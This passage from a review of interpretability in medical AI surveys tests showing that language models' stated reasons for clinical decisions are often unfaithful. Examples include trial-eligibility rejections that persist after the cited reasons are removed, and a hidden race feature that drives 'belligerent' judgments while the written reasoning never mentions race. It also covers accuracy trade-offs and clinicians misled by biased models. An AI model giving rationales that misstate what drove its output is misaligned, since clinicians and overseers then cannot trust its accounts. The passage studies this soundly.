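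Removing all of a model's stated reasons at once avoids the problem of overlapping evidence. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) reports such a test for models that decide whether a patient can join a clinical trial. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers altered the record so that the model's stated reasons no longer applied. GPT-4.1 reversed its decision most often, but in only 65.0% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 59.5%. A doctor who fixed the problems named in a rejection would therefore often find the patient rejected again. A separate language model checked that the altered records made sense, and it may have made mistakes. Even so, this test is probably the clearest medical evidence that stated reasons can be incomplete or wrong.

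### How researchers score written explanations

Most evaluations of medical explanations grade the text without intervening on the model. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers score clinical reasoning.

The easiest way to evaluate a model's explanation is to compare it with a reference. *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* (Wang, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) describes MedExQA, a benchmark that compares each explanation with several written by experts, using measures of word overlap such as BLEU and ROUGE. If the reference is "High lactate and fast breathing suggest sepsis", an explanation that inserts "do not" before "suggest" contains all seven of its words but means the opposite. "Lactate is up and she is tachypnoeic, consistent with sepsis" is a good paraphrase but contains only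 three of the seven. Wang, Mercer and colleagues therefore consider expert ratings essential.

Experts can tell whether an explanation's medical content is correct. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate models' answers to 30 health questions from an online forum. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, while the laypeople gave them all similar ratings. But a physician who reads a sound argument for an answer cannot tell that the model produced it because of a hint in the prompt.

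A correlation between a model's diagnosis and reasoning scores does not rule out superficial pattern-matching, because a model that guessed the diagnosis from a superficial pattern and then wrote the textbook reasons for it would score well on both. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from a rank correlation of 0.85 between the two scores across 3,033 combinations of case and model.

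Expert time is expensive, so researchers increasingly have another language model grade the explanations. Petridis, Margaritis and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic AI in Medicine; improved performance and explainability*, did this for xHAIM, a system in which a language model finds and summarises the relevant parts of a patient's record and a separate classifier makes the prediction. A language model then uses the prediction and relevant documents to write an explanation with citations.

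Two people rated 50 explanations for each of two tasks on scales from 1 to 5. ChatGPT then graded 1,000 explanations in two stages. One prompt had it list possible faults, and a second had it assign scores using that list as a guide.

| Task and rater | Citations | Facts | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, two people | 4.26, 4.00 | 4.26, 3.96 | 3.84, 3.80 |
| Fluid around the lungs, ChatGPT | 4.15 | 4.14 | 3.85 |
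| Death within 48 hours, two people | 3.74, 3.68 | 3.64, 3.70 | 4.00, 3.80 |
| Death within 48 hours, ChatGPT | 3.54 | 3.48 | 3.86 |

ChatGPT's average ratings were close to the human raters' averages, but it may have given low ratings to different explanations. The explanations for deaths had worse citations and more factual problems, yet both ChatGPT and the human raters rated their overall quality about as high or slightly higher. Fluent writing may have made up for some of the errors.

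None of these scores measures faithfulness. According to one explanation, a patient has a low risk of death and the classifier "likely weighed" her improving lungs more heavily than her heart disease. "Likely" is appropriate because this is a guess. The language model can cite the right X-ray report and describe it accurately without any information about whether that report affected the classifier. Two classifiers that gave this patient the same low risk for different reasons could receive the same explanation, with the same scores. To test faithfulness, the researchers could have removed the X-ray report, rerun the classifier and checked whether the predicted risk rose.

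### Looking at features inside the models

Some researchers examine the model's internal activity instead of its written explanations. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents this activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it, then raise or lower its activation to see how the output changes.

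In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used this method on two small Gemma models. They found a feature that was active on mentions of Black patients and also on "cocaine" and "incarceration" in hospital notes. They then gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Raising the feature increased the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. Raising an equivalent feature for white patients had little effect. None of the written reasoning mentioned race, and one output cited stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication instead.

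The manipulation was artificial, since the researchers changed the model's internal state rather than the notes, but it revealed an association missing from the explanations. Switching off the race features did little to fix the problem on more realistic tasks, such as deciding whether to give pain relief, where it changed the models' preference between "yes" and "no" by at most 2.9%. Simply telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap between Black and white patients in four of five tasks.

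Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, looked for broad disease categories inside 11 open models, using up to 8,617 hospital discharge summaries. In the Qwen models, the best single feature for a category, such as circulatory disease, identified the matching notes with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92. Adding the category's pattern to a model's internal activity raised the probability of the correct category by 4 to 8 percentage points. In the Gemma models the gain was at most 2 points, and in two of them it was indistinguishable from zero. A concept that is easy to find inside a model can therefore have little measurable effect on its answers.

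Vaidyanathan and colleagues also checked whether these internal patterns predicted which of two answers clinicians would prefer. Agreement across all pairs was 56%, which could be chance. It rose to 76% for the quarter of pairs in which the pattern's strength differed most. Only two raters took part, one of them a medical student.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) found that ten features could recover up to 87.8% of the performance of a medical-imaging network's full internal description. A person could inspect ten features, if their labels are accurate. But so far this research identifies broad concepts and a few bad associations, and it cannot give a nurse a complete explanation of why a model suspects sepsis in one patient.

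### Consequences for the three positions

Rudin's supporters can fairly say that a language model does not become interpretable just because it writes out reasons. A better option for them is to have explicit rules make the decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* describes a trial-matching system, VERDICT, that derives both its decision and its stated reasons from formal conditions, so the two have to agree. The remaining weak point is turning a free-text record into formal inputs. If the system misreads a blood test, its explanation will accurately reflect how it reached a wrong decision.

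The results also support testing a model rather than asking it for reasons. Hint tests and altered records require no access to a model's internals, and they expose faults that ordinary exam scores miss. ChatGPT-5 answered 92% of the unaltered questions correctly. Tests therefore need to include misleading notes and changed facts, as well as new patients. Allen and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to make language models interpretable. That view still seems reasonable for whole models, although researchers can now examine some parts.

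Written reasons are least useful in safety cases like the one Jia and colleagues built, which used attributions to argue that their ventilator network had learned valid clinical associations. A language model's reasons cannot support such a claim by themselves, because a model that relied on a shortcut could write the same sensible reasons. A safety case could instead include results from hint and altered-record tests on the exact model version, prompt and task that the hospital will use.

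The reasons a model gives may still be worth displaying. If it writes that a surgical patient's lactate has doubled since noon, a nurse can look up the result, and that check is useful whether or not lactate influenced the model.

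## How much accuracy interpretability costs

The claim that interpretability reduces accuracy can mean that an interpretable model must always be less accurate, that interpretable models are less accurate on average, or that the interpretable model for a particular task is less accurate than the best opaque one. A hospital choosing a sepsis model only needs to know whether the third claim is true for its own task. The first two matter because people use them to guess the answer without comparing models on the task.

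A simple model may be as accurate as a flexible one, or more accurate. Boosted trees can reproduce the predictions of a points score, though the reverse is usually impossible. With unlimited data, the best flexible model would therefore be at least as accurate as the best simple one. But the two could tie, and hospitals have limited data. A flexible model may fit chance patterns in the training records and then predict less accurately than a simple one for new patients.

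### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that accurate models generally have to be complex. In the same paper he described the Rashomon effect, on which Rudin bases her case for simple models. He named it after a film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

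R(θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

F is the collection of models under consideration, L(f) is the average error, or loss, of model f on the training data, f* is the model with the lowest loss, and θ is a small margin. If the best sepsis model has a loss of 0.100 and θ is 0.005, the set contains every model with a loss of up to 0.105.

A large Rashomon set can be expected to contain a simple model if every good model has a simple one close to it. Each possible model can be pictured as a point in space, with models that make similar predictions close together. If there is a simple model within a distance δ of every good model, then any ball of radius δ that is centred on a good model and fits inside the Rashomon set must contain a simple model. If ten such balls fit without overlapping, the set contains at least ten simple models.

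As a rough illustration, suppose that 1% of all models are good and that the simple models are a random sample of 500. The chance that none of the 500 is good is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If only 0.01% of all models are good, that chance rises to about 95%. Semenova and colleagues use a similar example, though they note that nobody would pick simple models at random.

The argument needs three conditions:

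- Simple models must lie close to the good complex ones. If they are all bunched together elsewhere, they can miss the set completely.
- The loss must change smoothly, so that a close neighbour of a good model is also good.
- The set must be large enough for the balls to fit inside it.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify. *Interpretable Machine Learning* suggests checking indirectly by running several very different algorithms on the data. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and it is worth looking for a simple model.

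Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee is limited. A simple model in the set can have an average loss up to θ higher than the best model's, and the gap can be larger for a small group of patients. "Simple" is defined mathematically here, so a nurse may not be able to read a model that meets the definition. Finding the model may also take a lot of computing.

Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that large Rashomon sets, in which many models perform about equally well, are common where outcomes are noisy, that is, where patients with identical records can have different outcomes. Noise also makes complex models generalise badly, which pushes developers towards simpler ones. Rudin recalls a project to predict manhole fires in New York in which boosting did no better than logistic regression. Engineers who read the regression spotted problems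 in the data, and fixing them made the predictions more accurate. Interpretability can therefore improve accuracy, though one project does not show how often it does.

### The average across studies of patient records

Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, examined 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that compared logistic regression with machine learning. They checked each of the 282 usable comparisons in these studies for five possible sources of bias, such as an unsound test procedure or giving the two models different inputs.

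They measured differences in the logit of the AUROC, ln[AUROC / (1 − AUROC)], because AUROC cannot go above 1. The last column below converts their results back to AUROC for a task on which logistic regression scores 0.80.

| Comparisons | Number | Machine learning's advantage in logit (95% interval) | Equivalent AUROC for machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 282 | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) | 0.84 (0.82 to 0.85) |
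| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.85 (0.83 to 0.86) |
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.80 (0.77 to 0.83) |

Machine learning's apparent advantage came from the comparisons with a high risk of bias. This is strong evidence against assuming that opaque models are usually much better. But the interval for the fairer comparisons allows an average difference of about 0.03 in either direction.

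The review also did not compare readable models with opaque ones. Its machine-learning group included single decision trees, which are often readable and lowered the group's average because they did worse than the other algorithms. Most of the studies were small, with a median of 1,250 patients, and flexible models tend to need more data, so the result may not apply to a hospital with several hundred thousand records.

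### Recent comparisons on larger datasets

Şakiroğlu and Çolak (2026), in *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, studied 387,407 emergency visits to one Boston hospital. Two hours after each patient arrived, their models predicted whether the hospital would admit the patient. They trained the models on earlier patients and tested them on 77,481 visits by later patients.

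Three other studies compared boosted trees with logistic regression. *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes* predicted which emergency patients would soon become critically ill. *Prediction of in-hospital death among patients admitted to a tertiary care hospital* used ten years of admissions, and *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) tested its models on 62,285 hospital stays.

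| Task | Readable model | AUROC | Boosted trees | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency admission | Explainable boosting machine | 0.817 | 0.821 | 0.004 (0.0015 to 0.0065) |
| Emergency admission | Logistic regression | 0.742 | 0.821 | 0.079 |
| Critical illness after triage | Logistic regression | | | 0.015 (−0.010 to 0.040) |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.904 (0.890 to 0.917) | 0.916 (0.905 to 0.928) | 0.013 |
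| Readmission | Logistic regression | 0.675 | 0.696 (0.691 to 0.701) | 0.021 |

The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The emergency admission results show that accuracy depends heavily on which readable model researchers choose. Admission was more likely when pulse pressure (the gap between the upper and lower blood pressure readings) was either very narrow or very wide. An additive model can fit that curve, but a plain logistic regression can only fit a straight line. Rudin similarly thinks Breiman saw a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability because he compared complex models with linear ones and poorly optimised trees.

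Additive models also did about as well as less interpretable models at predicting death after a heart transplant. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* predicted death within a year, training on transplants up to 2016 and testing on 9,255 from 2020 to 2022. An explainable boosting machine had an AUROC of 0.647 and a simpler additive model had 0.645. None of the random forests, boosted trees or neural networks did better than 0.646.

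Shortening the models reduced accuracy more. The explainable boosting machine had 42 terms. Nomograms with 10 and 11 terms, derived from a neural network and boosted trees, were not detectably worse, but an 8-term nomogram derived from a random forest scored 0.023 lower (95% interval 0.011 to 0.036). A hospital that wants a model short enough to fit on a card may therefore lose accuracy that a longer but still readable model would keep.

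Results outside medicine are similar. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested six methods on 40 general datasets. The explainable boosting machine had the highest average AUROC, 0.919, compared with 0.917 for two kinds of boosted trees. Its lead came from the 16 synthetic datasets. On the 24 real ones, a boosted tree method was ahead by about 0.001. More compact rule-based models averaged 0.905 to 0.912.

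Some of these studies also examined calibration. After Şakiroğlu and Çolak adjusted their additive model's probabilities using held-out training data, its calibration slope on the test patients was 0.984, where 1 is ideal and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme. In the readmission study, one boosted tree model had the best AUROC, but another, whose AUROC was 0.007 lower, had the best Brier score, which is the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes. Christodoulou and colleagues found that 79% of the studies they reviewed did not address calibration, so much less is known about whether interpretability affects it.

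### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models are large networks that learn from many tables in advance. Given a new table, they use its labelled rows as examples and make predictions without further training. They are opaque, so if they were much more accurate than older methods, choosing an interpretable model would mean giving up more accuracy than before.

So far, tabular foundation models have clearly outperformed logistic regression on some clinical datasets but not on most. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) reports results for logistic regression and TabPFN, a well-known tabular foundation model, on nine clinical classification datasets. On eight of them, the two models' AUROCs differed by at most 0.016, and logistic regression was ahead on two of the eight. On the ninth, a kidney dataset, TabPFN had an AUROC of 0.818,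 compared with 0.688 for logistic regression.

TabPFN's average advantage over logistic regression across the nine datasets is 0.018, but it falls to 0.004 without the kidney dataset. Logistic regression would be a poor choice for the kidney dataset but would lose little accuracy on the other eight, so the overall average represents neither case well. An additive model might have closed some of the gap on the kidney data.

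Other opaque models are often as good as boosted trees. *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (2025) found that no neural network or foundation model consistently beat boosted trees on eICU, a database of intensive care patients from many hospitals. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) cites clinical studies in which TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, was well calibrated in some settings but less so when the outcome was rare, as it is for many hospital alerts.

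Much of these models' complexity also seems unnecessary. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) replaced 96% of the main processing blocks in TabPFN-3 with a simple linear calculation. On a set of intensive care records, the AUROC fell by only 0.009. This fits Rudin's view that clinical tables rarely need very complex models, although the shortened network is still opaque.

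### A cost that varies by task

Researchers in OHDSI, an international network that studies health records, looked directly for a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. *EXPLORE* compared eight algorithms on five prediction tasks using Dutch primary care records. One of the algorithms, also called EXPLORE, searches exhaustively for the best short rule with at most five inputs. Random forests, boosted trees and LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak inputs, consistently had the best AUROCs. Ordinary decision trees and the short rules came next.

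The researchers conclude that complex models generally do better, by an amount that depends on the task. *Trade-offs in the design of explainable prediction models for health care*, by Markus, Kors and colleagues, summarises the network's work in the same way. However, LASSO, which produces a weighted sum, was among the best methods. The results are therefore better evidence that very short models lose accuracy than that readable ones do.

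These results also count against some of Rudin's optimism. She says that optimised decision trees are accurate enough for most noisy problems, but GOSDT-G, an optimised tree method she helped develop, did worse here than ordinary decision trees. The EXPLORE algorithm found between 1,381 and 20,320 nearly equivalent rules per task, but boosted trees still outperformed them. A large Rashomon set of short rules shows that many of them are about as good as the best short rule, which may be worse than a complex model.

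### Images and signals

These results provide little evidence about scans, whose pixels have no readable meaning. Christodoulou and colleagues excluded models that make predictions from individual images or signals. Rudin's argument from noise is also weaker for scans. She points out that a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so chance plays little part in the label, and that complex networks dominate such problems.

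Medical images fall somewhere in between. A scan may be enough to determine whether a bone is broken but not whether the patient will be alive in a year. If Rudin is right about noise, using an interpretable model should reduce accuracy less for predictions like one-year survival, though researchers would need to test this inference.

In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network first turns the image into a list of named findings, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. A simple model then makes the prediction from that list alone. A radiologist who disagrees with a finding can correct it and see how the prediction changes.

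The 2HELPS2B seizure score is structured like a concept bottleneck, except that a person identifies the findings. Its accuracy shows that a short list of findings can capture much of the useful information in a signal. But a concept bottleneck can lose accuracy in two ways. The network may get a finding wrong, or an accurate prediction may depend on something missing from the list. Adding findings reduces the second problem, but experts have to label more training images and the list becomes harder to read.

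Prototype networks, which compare parts of an image with learned examples, do not need a complete list of findings. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, says that such networks have matched the accuracy of unconstrained ones. The breast lesion model that Grote examined fell 0.07 short of radiologists, but that gap does not show how much accuracy was lost to interpretability because the comparison was not with an unconstrained network.

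For signals, the accuracy lost depends on the model's design. Adding an attention layer to a network for hospital records lowered AUROC by about 0.015 in the PyHealth benchmark, while Jia and colleagues reported a gap of almost 0.10 between their ventilator network and logistic regression. The attention layer gave better explanations but left the network opaque, so the small loss doesn't show how much accuracy a readable model would lose.

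### How comparisons go wrong

Researchers often put more effort into one of the models they compare. Only seven of the 71 studies in Christodoulou and colleagues' review clearly checked whether logistic regression needed curves instead of straight lines. For the most common machine-learning methods, at least half of the studies using them did not make clear how they chose the settings. If both models are badly fitted, the gap between them is weak evidence of how well either could perform.

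Small studies, by contrast, can miss a real difference. *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* compared logistic regression with machine learning on 78 patients. The AUROCs differed by at most 0.015, but the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.031 or more. The paper rightly warns that finding no difference does not show the methods are equivalent.

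A better approach is to decide in advance how much loss of accuracy is acceptable. The heart transplant study required each nomogram to keep at least 90% of the original model's discrimination above chance (an AUROC of 0.5). For an original scoring 0.646, the nomogram had to score at least 0.9 × 0.146 + 0.5 = 0.631, and the whole confidence interval had to meet this threshold. The 90% figure is a judgement, but it is stated openly, so readers can dispute it.

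Comparing results from separate studies is also misleading. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reviewed models that predict which stroke patients will do badly even after doctors reopen a blocked artery. Regression models had an average AUROC of 0.83 and machine-learning models 0.81. But the machine-learning results ranged from 0.65 to 0.98, and the studies used different patients, so the averages do not show which method is better.

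Testing at one hospital or in one period can miss changes in accuracy much larger than the gaps between models. In *Real-world risk stratification for coronary heart disease*, a combined model's AUROC fell from 0.952 on past records to 0.888 on patients the researchers followed forward in time. That drop of 0.064 is several times the difference between boosted trees and a good additive model in the emergency department. Şakiroğlu and Çolak tested on later patients but at the same hospital, so their gap of 0.004 might be larger, smaller or reversed elsewhere.

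AUROC can also differ between models that lead to the same decisions. Suppose a hospital replaces the invented sepsis model's probabilities with a yes or no at the 6% threshold. The nurses get the same alerts, but the AUROC falls from about 0.80 to 0.71 because the model no longer ranks patients within the yes group or the no group. Short rules that only answer yes or no have the same disadvantage, so AUROC may exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by using them.

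### From an AUROC gap to patients

Converting an AUROC gap into patients requires a threshold and an assumption about the scores. The invented sepsis model catches 24 of 40 cases per 1,000 patients and has a specificity of 82.5%, meaning that it correctly gives no alert for 82.5% of patients without sepsis. If the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow bell curves of equal width, then

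sensitivity = Φ( √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(specificity) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. The table keeps the number of false alarms at 168 and assumes, as before, that one in eight missed cases leads to death or lasting organ damage.

| AUROC | Cases caught per 1,000 patients | Extra cases caught | Serious harms avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
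| 0.80 | 24.0 | | |
| 0.81 | 24.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.82 | 25.6 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.85 | 28.1 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.90 | 32.4 | 8.4 | 1.0 |

An AUROC gap of 0.02 therefore means the more accurate model catches one or two more cases per 1,000 patients. In a hospital with 50,000 admissions a year, it would catch about 80 more cases and avoid about 10 serious harms, if staff responded equally well to both models. A gap of 0.004, like the one between the additive model and boosted trees in the emergency department, would mean avoiding about two serious harms a year.

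The readable sepsis model in the earlier example, which catches 20 cases instead of 24, would have an AUROC of about 0.75, a gap of 0.05. In the recent comparisons on patient records, gaps that large appeared only when the readable model was plain logistic regression, and then only on a minority of tasks.

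## Whether explanations reveal harmful model behaviour

A hospital that chooses an opaque model for its extra accuracy still has to find the model's faults. The evidence that explanations help with this is better for engineers than for clinicians, and even for engineers it depends on the kind of fault. Before anyone uses the model, engineers can inspect hundreds of explanations, change the inputs and rerun it. A nurse checking the model's output for one patient has a single explanation and a few minutes to consider it.

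### How researchers exposed the COVID-19 shortcuts

The best-known success of explanations is exposing X-ray networks that relied on laterality markers. DeGrave and colleagues had grounds for suspicion before they computed any heatmaps. In the usual training data, the positive images were 408 X-rays collected from scientific papers and websites, while the more than 112,000 negative images came from a single American hospital. A network could use any consistent difference between the two sources to predict the diagnosis.

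The investigation had four parts:

1. The researchers tested the networks on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, where half of the predictive performance disappeared.
2. They looked for innocent reasons. Simpler models did no better on the Spanish images, and the gap remained when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.
3. They computed heatmaps, and also trained networks to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and the reverse. Both methods pointed to the markers. The heatmaps also highlighted arrows, image edges and the outline of the heart.
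4. They edited the images. Besides swapping the markers, they moved the collarbone region to the top edge of an X-ray, which raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

The Spanish test revealed a problem without using any explanations. The heatmaps then suggested possible causes, and the edits confirmed some of them. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where the team worked, reports that the published version of the study examined several models others had proposed for detecting COVID-19, so the problem was not limited to one network.

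DeGrave and colleagues also argue that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut. Their networks could learn to recognise a patient's sex in both collections of images. If men were more likely to have COVID-19 in both places, a network that relied on sex would remain fairly accurate at the new hospital without detecting disease. This shows only that the networks could have used sex, not that they did. The evidence is stronger for the patient's position in the image, which the networks did use and which differed between positive and negative images in both collections.

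A heatmap works best for finding a fault confined to one spot, such as a model's reliance on a marker in the image. Signs of a patient's sex may be spread across the whole chest, and a heatmap that highlighted the chest would look normal. This is a good reason to combine explanations with outside testing.

### Shortcuts nobody has thought of

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would help an engineer who, unlike the COVID-19 researchers, did not know roughly what to look for. They deliberately built faulty networks using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of every child who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate bone maturity. They called a network faulty if adding the tag to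 other X-rays switched more than 85% of them to the pre-puberty category, and sound if none of the shortcuts they tested switched more than 10%.

They scored heatmaps with a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. These are the results for two of the four heatmap methods on the hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
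|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's heatmap of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network's heatmap of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound networks' heatmaps of the same untagged image | 0.35 | 0.75 |

In the first row, both methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, which is encouraging. But they also highlighted it, though somewhat less, when the network ignored it, so an engineer who saw a bright tag could reject a sound model. Guided backpropagation did best in the first row, but earlier tests found it insensitive to a network's weights, so it may highlight any sharp-edged object. DeGrave and colleagues avoided relying on highlights alone by swapping the markers before they concluded that the networks used them.

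The last row represents an engineer who does not know about the tag and happens to look only at images without one, so the heatmaps have no tag to highlight. With guided backpropagation, the faulty network's heatmaps looked much like the sound network's. With integrated gradients they looked different, but an engineer with only one model could not make that comparison.

An engineer's chance of seeing an image that contains the shortcut depends on how common the shortcut is. If 1% of X-rays carry the tag that the model uses as a shortcut and the engineer inspects 50 heatmaps chosen at random, the chance of seeing at least one tagged image is about 40%. If 10% carry it, the chance is over 99%. The COVID-19 markers were easy to come across, so Adebayo and colleagues' test is harder than some real audits.

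The heatmaps failed to reveal Adebayo and colleagues' third shortcut, a blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. Real faults can be equally hard to see. The researchers cite a network that was meant to detect hip fractures but relied on the type of scanner.

They also tested two other kinds of explanation, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user defines, such as "hospital tag". It detected the tag and a striped pattern, and gave fewer false alarms than heatmaps, but the user has to think of the concept first. Influence functions, which Jia and colleagues used in their safety case to find harmful training records, worked only if the engineer chose a test image that contained the shortcut.

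Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings for the faulty model:

| Explanation | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 |

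Adebayo and colleagues rightly conclude that only TCAV led people to reject the faulty model, and only when they had a warning. Heatmaps still helped somewhat without one. People who saw them gave the sound model a 4 and the faulty one a 3, while people who saw no explanation gave both a 4. A rating of 3 might lead a careful engineer to run more tests. Influence functions did worse, because people who saw them gave both models a 3.

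*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some post-hoc methods may detect unknown shortcuts. It measures how much a method's explanations differ between models that rely on a shortcut and models that do not. This is a reasonable way to choose an explanation method, but an engineer examining a single model might not notice a difference that a computer can measure across many.

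Doctors who read the pneumonia model found a fault they had not been looking for, a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. They could find it because the model's terms listed everything it used, whereas a heatmap shows only what mattered in a single image.

### Checking the data as well as the model

Engineers can also look for shortcuts in the training data, without explaining any model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one suspected shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. If a detector that responds only to sharpness separates COVID-19 images from the others with an AUROC clearly different from 0.5, then sharpness predicts the diagnosis in that dataset.

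The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Sharpness affects the whole image, much like the blur that Adebayo and colleagues' heatmaps failed to expose, so this method addresses one of the heatmaps' weaknesses.

It has the same limitation as TCAV, because somebody has to think of the shortcut before training a detector for it. A clean result also applies only to the dataset as tested, because combining two clean datasets can create a shortcut that neither has alone. DeGrave and colleagues took their Spanish positive images from BIMCV, one of the three clean datasets, and their negative images from another Spanish collection. Networks trained on the combination still performed badly elsewhere.

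*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents AutoQC, a free tool that screens large X-ray collections before training. It gives developers statistics about the images and flags some for human review. This can prevent a network from learning a shortcut, and it takes less work than discovering the fault after training. But AutoQC does not show whether a finished model uses a shortcut that remains in the data. Developers still have to test that by changing the suspicious feature and rerunning the model.

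### Clinicians given a biased model

Some faults will get past developers, and regulators have hoped that clinicians would catch them by reading explanations. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised trial. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part online. Each could review nine short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or some combination of these. Accuracy was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments, according to MDedge.

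The clinicians saw two cases without AI, to establish a baseline. They also saw three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps alongside the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave anyone aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The model's heatmaps highlighted features related to age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. In principle, this fault should have been easy to catch, because no doctor would use such features to diagnose pneumonia.

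| What clinicians saw | Change from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Clinicians did considerably worse with the biased model than with no AI, whether or not they saw heatmaps. The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made things slightly worse or undone more than half of the damage. Even at the favourable end of the interval, clinicians would still have done better without the model.

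The 4.4-point gain with the standard model is also weak evidence that heatmaps help. Most of the gain came from the prediction. The heatmap group gained only 1.5 points more than the group shown only the prediction, and the uncertainty in each group's result is larger than that difference.

Healthcare Dive reports that the researchers thought clinicians' limited knowledge of AI might explain the result. Training might therefore help, though the trial did not test it. The setting may also have affected the result. Participants saw only three biased predictions each, so they had little chance to notice a pattern, and they could not examine the patient or ask a colleague. But they also did not have to care for other patients at the same time.

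### Trials in which explanations added little

Several trials with clinicians have found that the prediction clearly helps and the explanation adds little, as Jabbour and colleagues found with their standard model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with a prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and a heatmap. The last increase was not statistically significant. This study was one of only eight (15.7%) that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

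*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* reports a trial in which nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days with the model's estimate and 14.3 days when the model also showed similar parts of earlier images. The improvement from the explanations could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better by copying its estimates. However, they had no training in estimating age by eye and might do better at a familiar task.

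The effect of explanations varied widely between participants, which the averages do not show. One participant agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some participants became less accurate. Those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to have improved, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would improve. A hospital therefore could not use the results to decide which staff should see explanations.

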